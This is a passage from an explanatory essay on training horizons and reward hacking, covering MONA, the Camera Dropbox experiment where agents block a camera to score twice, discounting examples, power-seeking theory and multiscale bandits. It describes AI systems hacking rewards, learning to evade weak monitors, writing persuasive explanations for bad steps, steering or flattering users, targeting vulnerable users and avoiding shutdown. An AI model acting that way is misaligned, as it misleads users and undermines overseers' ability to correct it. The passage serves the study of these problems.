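Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. They think it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for MONA to produce AlphaGo's move 37, because the foresight behind the move surprised even experts. The method excludes excellent strategies that people can't understand, along with harmful ones.

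A system scored on approval can still do things people can't do themselves. Suppose the approval for each step is an accurate forecast of how well an expert would do from there. The system can always choose the expert's own next step, and will choose another only if the forecast for that step is at least as good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system that optimises this score perfectly does at least as well as the expert. If the forecasts instead assume the best possible continuation, the system finds the best possible strategy. The loss in capability comes from forecast errors, which are likely to be largest for unfamiliar ideas.

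A system could explain an unfamiliar step before the overseer scores it. The biologist may not see why she should log the temperature of every dish until the oracle tells her that warm spots in an incubator can kill cells. Explanations would let the overseer approve more good ideas, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that they also make single-step hacking more likely, since the system can learn to write persuasive explanations for bad steps.

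Designers also have to choose how much work counts as one step. MONA offers no protection within a step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. If the oracle submitted the biologist's data analysis in ten steps, the overseer could inspect each one but would also have to forecast its value.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm, so the loss of performance wasn't worthwhile. They advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all, because ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach a system to evade it.

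In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still present MONA's main benefit as removing the incentive for multi-step hacks that an overseer couldn't detect, and say that approval keeps it competitive because a system can still learn long plans whose benefits the overseer can recognise and forecast. Ngo's objection still applies to plans whose benefits the overseer can't forecast. The summary describes monitoring tools that Google has used in its products and internal systems, but mentions no such use of MONA.

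In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah gave a different reason for expecting limited horizons. Speaking for himself, he said that developers might train systems over a week or a month at most. He expects a system trained this way to seek a high score within that period, and thinks that taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. He couldn't rule out that short-term deception might develop into something more ambitious.

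That reassurance is about catastrophe, and it is weaker for ordinary steering. Within a month, the ministry's oracle could exaggerate a forecast and earn points on the easier questions that follow. MONA would remove that reward, provided the overseer scored each forecast before seeing what the ministry asked next.

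## Discount factors and cut-offs: the Camera Dropbox experiment and a worked example

A designer can choose many horizons between scoring one answer and scoring everything that follows. The designer might hope to find one long enough to reward clarifying questions but too short to reward steering. Farquhar and colleagues looked for such a horizon in a simulated world small enough for a computer to work out the best behaviour at every horizon from one step to fifty.

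### A camera that ends the episode

Camera Dropbox is a grid, usually four cells by four, with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designer wants the agent to push in one box and stop. But the agent can block the camera by leaving one box in the bottom row, push the other box in without ending the episode, and then push in the blocking box for a second point.

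The reward for the second box equals the total penalty for a hundred steps, and an episode lasts at most fifty steps. An agent that counts rewards and penalties over the whole episode therefore gains by blocking the camera whenever it has enough time left to earn the second reward.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for a designer who wants exactly one box in the hole. They then set the approval for each move according to how well that policy would do after it. To imitate a less reliable overseer, they added random noise to these approvals.

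When approval was perfect, a horizon of one step (MONA) was enough for the agent to push in one box and stop. When approval was noisy, the agent often failed to push in any box at short horizons, did what the designer wanted at intermediate ones, and blocked the camera at long ones. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

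Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon. It hacked less than it did with very noisy approval, so approval from a bad overseer can be worse than no approval at all.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the hack by using four partly transparent boxes and changing how many the agent needed to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon before it began to hack. A larger grid made both the hack and the intended behaviour take longer, so it shifted the useful range without changing the pattern. The researchers point out that real designers won't know how many steps a hack takes and will have to guess cautiously.

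In another test, an agent that always hacked at the start unlearned the hack under MONA training in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This agent already knew the hack and gave it up when training stopped rewarding it, so a short horizon can do more than keep an agent from discovering a hack.

The approval in these tests came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, and few overseers could supply such a policy. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath replaced it with learned approval. Heath trained two classifiers on recorded attempts, one to estimate the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the chance that it belonged to a hack. The difference between the two estimates served as approval.

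| Training | Hacked | Did what the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The last row comes from a run of only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the 0% may not mean that learned approval is safe. Heath tried only horizons of one and four steps, mostly with one run per setting. Learning to recognise hacks also requires examples of them, but MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise the hack.

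### A cut-off in place of a fading horizon

The horizon in Camera Dropbox is a cut-off. Rewards count until a fixed number of steps have passed, and after that they don't count at all. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. Written so that M = 1 gives MONA, the objective is

credit for the answer at turn t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹rₜ₊ₘ₋₁ + A

where A is the approval at the end of the window. If M covers the whole episode, this becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. A discount factor never quite removes any later reward, whereas a cut-off can give the next few their full value and remove the rest.

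The removal is incomplete when M is greater than 1. Suppose M is 2, so today's answer gets credit for tomorrow's reward. Tomorrow's reward depends on tomorrow's answer, which training shapes partly through the reward on the day after. Rewards beyond the cut-off can therefore still affect today's answer indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, but expect it to be milder than the incentives of ordinary training. An agent can also learn a hack that takes longer than its window if the preparatory steps happen to increase reward within the window too.

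Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the system receives a reward or a response it could react to. By that definition, the oracle that spends six hours on a proof and runs programs along the way takes many steps, although the mathematician sees only one answer. Scoring only the finished proof therefore uses a long horizon over the oracle's own work, even if the oracle gets no credit for the mathematician's next question.

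Lengthening the step has much the same effect as lengthening the horizon, so Farquhar and colleagues also advise keeping each step safely shorter than the time the system would need to do unacceptable harm. A weak system might be allowed a long step, but one far more capable than people might need a very short one, and nobody knows how short.

### Why a longer horizon can earn less

Farquhar and colleagues say a longer horizon generally makes a system more powerful, with more potential for hacking, but they give a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two three-step paths. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the path that earns 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the other and earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the first path and −1, 10 and −100 on the second would produce these results, because the first path is ahead after one step, behind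 after two and far ahead after three. An agent is sure of choosing the best path only if it counts all the rewards.

A discount factor can mislead in the same way. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where going left earns 10 points immediately, while going right earns 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the agent go right, and raising it again to 0.8 makes it go left. A designer who sees safe behaviour at two discount factors can't assume that the agent will behave safely at every value between them.

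Short horizons can also help when a system plans with an inaccurate model of the world. For *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds and gave a planner limited data about each. They judged its choices with a discount factor of 0.99 but let it plan with a lower one. With little data, planning with a lower factor often led to better choices, and the best factor rose as the data increased.

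Their explanation is overfitting, which means learning chance features of the data instead of real patterns. When γ is 0, the planner takes the highest immediate reward, so mistakes about what happens next can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could turn out to be the best, and the planner is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its data.

This could matter for CollabLLM, because looking further ahead would give errors in its simulated user more chance to affect training. Its results generally improved as the window widened, so the simulator was apparently good enough over one to three turns. But overfitting is a different problem from a faulty reward, because more data about the Camera Dropbox grid would only help the agent find the way to score twice.

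### A worked example

The figures in this illustration are invented. A chatbot can do either of two things instead of answering directly:

- **Clarifying** costs 0.4 points now, because a question contains no answer, and gains 0.5 on the next turn.
- **Steering** costs 0.1 points now, because the answer is slightly wrong. It makes the user's questions easier from the fifth later question onward, and each of those earns an extra 0.1. The questions continue indefinitely.

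With a discount factor, clarifying pays when 0.5γ is more than 0.4, so γ must be above 0.8. The later gains from steering add up to

0.1 × (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + …) = 0.1 × γ⁵ / (1 − γ)

Steering is therefore better for the chatbot than answering directly when γ⁵ / (1 − γ) is more than 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.755. The table shows how much the chatbot gains or loses by steering.

| What training counts | Clarifying | Steering | Which pays |
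|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | −0.05 | −0.04 | Neither |
| γ = 0.78 | −0.01 | +0.03 | Steering only |
| γ = 0.9 | +0.05 | +0.49 | Both |
| The next turn at full value, then nothing | +0.10 | −0.10 | Clarifying only |
| The next six turns at full value, then nothing | +0.10 | +0.10 | Both |

Some discount factors reward steering but not clarifying, and none reward clarifying alone. A cautious designer who chose 0.78 instead of 0.9 would therefore lose the clarifying questions and keep some of the steering. This happens because the gains from steering, though they take five times as long to arrive, never stop. At γ = 0.8, the next turn counts for 0.8 of its full value, while all the questions from the fifth onward count for about 1.64 in total.

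An undiscounted cut-off after the next turn removes the incentive to steer, as does any window of up to four later turns. With a window of five turns, steering scores the same as not steering, and with six it scores higher.

Discounting can sometimes work. If steering brought a benefit only from the tenth later question onward, it would be worthwhile only with a γ above about 0.835, so any value between 0.8 and 0.835 would reward clarifying but not steering. But that range is narrow, and the designer would have to know all these figures to find it, so the cut-off leaves more room for error.

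Now suppose steering also gains 0.2 on the next turn, perhaps because an alarming answer prompts an easier question. With the cut-off after that turn, steering loses 0.1 and gains 0.2, so it ends up 0.1 ahead, the same as clarifying. An earlier cut-off would remove the reward for both, and a later one would only increase the reward for steering.

### Which pays off sooner

An undiscounted cut-off can separate help from steering only if the gains from help outweigh its initial loss before the window closes and the gains from steering do not. Gains after the window closes don't count, however large they are. With a discount factor, size matters as well as timing, because a large enough gain can outweigh any delay.

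Camera Dropbox meets this condition because pushing in one box takes fewer steps than blocking the camera and pushing in two. For the same reason, making the hack harder widened the range of safe horizons.

The ministry's oracle doesn't meet it. If even one later question counts, its exaggerated forecast earns a total of 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 for its best forecast. Some useful actions might also take longer to improve its score. For example, advice to collect better employment data could improve its forecasts a year later, but any horizon long enough to credit the oracle for that improvement would also reward the exaggeration.

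Help often takes longer to have an effect than steering does. The biologist's temperature records become useful three questions later, and a hint may not help a student until the exam, while flattery can improve the next rating. An actual system will also have many ways to help and many ways to steer, all with different delays. Lengthening the window adds any help and any steering that take effect in the extra time. The designer has to worry about the quickest kind of steering that training could discover, which may be one nobody has thought of.

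Theory about more drastic forms of control, such as shutdown, supports the same conclusion. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and ask which actions would be best under most possible reward functions. When γ is 0, an ideal agent goes wherever the next reward is highest. When it cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions favour keeping many final outcomes within reach. Such agents tend to avoid being shut down because it usually leaves only one outcome.

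Turner and colleagues suspect that ideal agents with γ close to 1 would also tend to accumulate resources, but they don't prove it. Some of their results hold at every discount factor between 0 and 1. For example, more reward functions favour one action over another if it leaves open a matching copy of every option the other does, plus some useful extra ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that short-sighted agents might gather power that is useful soon, while far-sighted agents might gather power that lasts. Influence over the user's next question would be short-term power.

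These theorems describe perfect agents in simplified worlds, and they give equal weight to rearranged versions of a reward function, although designers choose rewards more carefully than that. Even so, the results give no reason to expect that every incentive for control disappears at some discount factor above 0.

### Where a session ends

The most common cut-off in conversation is the end of the session. With a session-level reward, the window shrinks as the session goes on. In a session of 20 turns, the first answer gets credit for 19 later turns and the last answer gets credit for none.

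With the original figures from the worked example, clarifying increases total reward on every turn except the last. Steering increases it only when at least six questions remain, such as on the first 14 turns of a 20-turn session, and never in a session of six turns or fewer. The same session-level reward can therefore be much safer for short tasks than for long ones. But if steering makes the very next question easier, it can increase total reward even in a two-turn session.

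The boundary also has to be outside the system's control. In Camera Dropbox, the agent scores twice by preventing the camera from ending the episode. A chatbot could do something similar if its session ended only when the user was satisfied. Steering on the first turn of a six-turn session has no net effect on its score, but it raises the score if the chatbot can draw out one more question. A fixed limit on the number of turns that count would remove this opportunity, but it would also withhold credit for help whose benefits come after the limit, on tasks that need more time.

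Many users come back, and some chatbots keep notes about them between sessions. Suppose a user opens a new session every three turns, so the easier questions that steering brings arrive in later sessions. If training scores each session separately, the earlier answer gets no credit for those questions, although it still affects what the user asks. The horizon depends on which rewards training counts, so memory alone doesn't extend it.

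The boundary also removes credit for useful work. A chatbot that asks which date format a user prefers may save them trouble every week, but it gets no credit for trouble saved after the session ends. Tutors likewise get no credit for the later benefits of encouraging a student to work alone.

Memory also makes manipulation within a session easier. A chatbot with notes from last week can single out vulnerable users in its first reply, as the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did.

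If a session's score includes something that happens after the session, such as whether the user returns within a week, the boundary disappears. A long-term metric lengthens a recommender's horizon in the same way.

### Letting the long-term reward choose between policies

Timing can't separate help from steering when both produce a reward on the next turn. Another approach is to limit what the long-term reward can change. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) train a system at two levels. A contextual bandit is a system that looks at a situation, picks an action and learns only from the reward for that action.

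At the lower level, the designer trains a small family of policies on short-term feedback. The designer can train them with different weights on the feedback, such as more for clicks or more for purchases, or train one policy and then adjust it, for example by making its wording more varied. At the upper level, a separate chooser picks one policy from the family based on information about the user. Only the chooser learns from the long-term reward.

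Rastogi and colleagues designed this method mainly to save data. A recommender may collect thousands of clicks for every decision to renew a subscription, so there is too little long-term feedback to train a whole system. In a numerical example with 50 settings, they used short-term data to set 49 and the long-term reward to set the last one. This cut the long-term data needed by about 98%.

They tested the design on simulated five-turn conversations with Llama-2-7b-chat. The chooser could give harmlessness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, or the reverse. Another language model scored each reply while playing either a child who wanted to avoid harmful content or an expert who wanted accurate and relevant answers. After the fifth turn, a larger model read the whole conversation and judged whether that user would be satisfied.

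The chooser learned to suit the weights to the user, and its conversations earned the best satisfaction scores, ahead of a chatbot that used the same weights for everyone and one that picked weights at random. Some replies scored acceptably on their own but spoiled the conversation by encouraging harm, a problem that showed up only in the score for the whole conversation.

The test was easy because the chooser only had to learn which of two options suited which of two kinds of user. Rastogi and colleagues didn't compare this approach with training every reply directly on the five-turn score, so the result doesn't show how much the restriction reduces usefulness.

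The same design could help with the worked example, even when steering is rewarded on the next turn. A designer could train one policy that asks when a request is unclear and another that always answers directly, then add a chooser that selects between them based on the session's total score. Clarifying scores 0.1 more than answering, so the chooser would pick the policy that asks. It couldn't pick the slightly wrong answer unless one of the policies already gave it, and single-question scoring would have trained both to avoid it. The designer would still have to add a reward for clarifying questions when training the policy that asks, because single-question scoring penalises them by 0.4.

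Like the program that chose exercises for the Taipei students, the chooser can learn which kind of help suits a person over time, but it can't use the long-term reward to invent a new kind.

The chooser can still steer users to some extent. Suppose the policy that puts more weight on helpfulness also flatters users a little more, and flattered users come back more often. If the long-term reward is the weekly return rate, the chooser will learn to give that policy to the users whom flattery brings back. The policy already learned to flatter during short-term training, so the chooser only has to select it. The same information about each user that makes the chooser useful also lets it single out vulnerable users. Rastogi and colleagues accept that their method could be used for harm and ask designers to be open about what they optimise.

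The protection also weakens as the chooser gets more options. Choosing between two policies once, at the start of a conversation, allows two possibilities, but choosing again on each of five turns allows 32, and a larger family of policies allows many more. With enough options, the chooser could in effect write the conversation itself, and the long-term reward would train it to steer.

Keeping the family fixed also matters. If a company regularly dropped the policies that did badly on the long-term reward and made new versions of those that did well, this would be a form of population-based training, which could bring back the incentive to steer.
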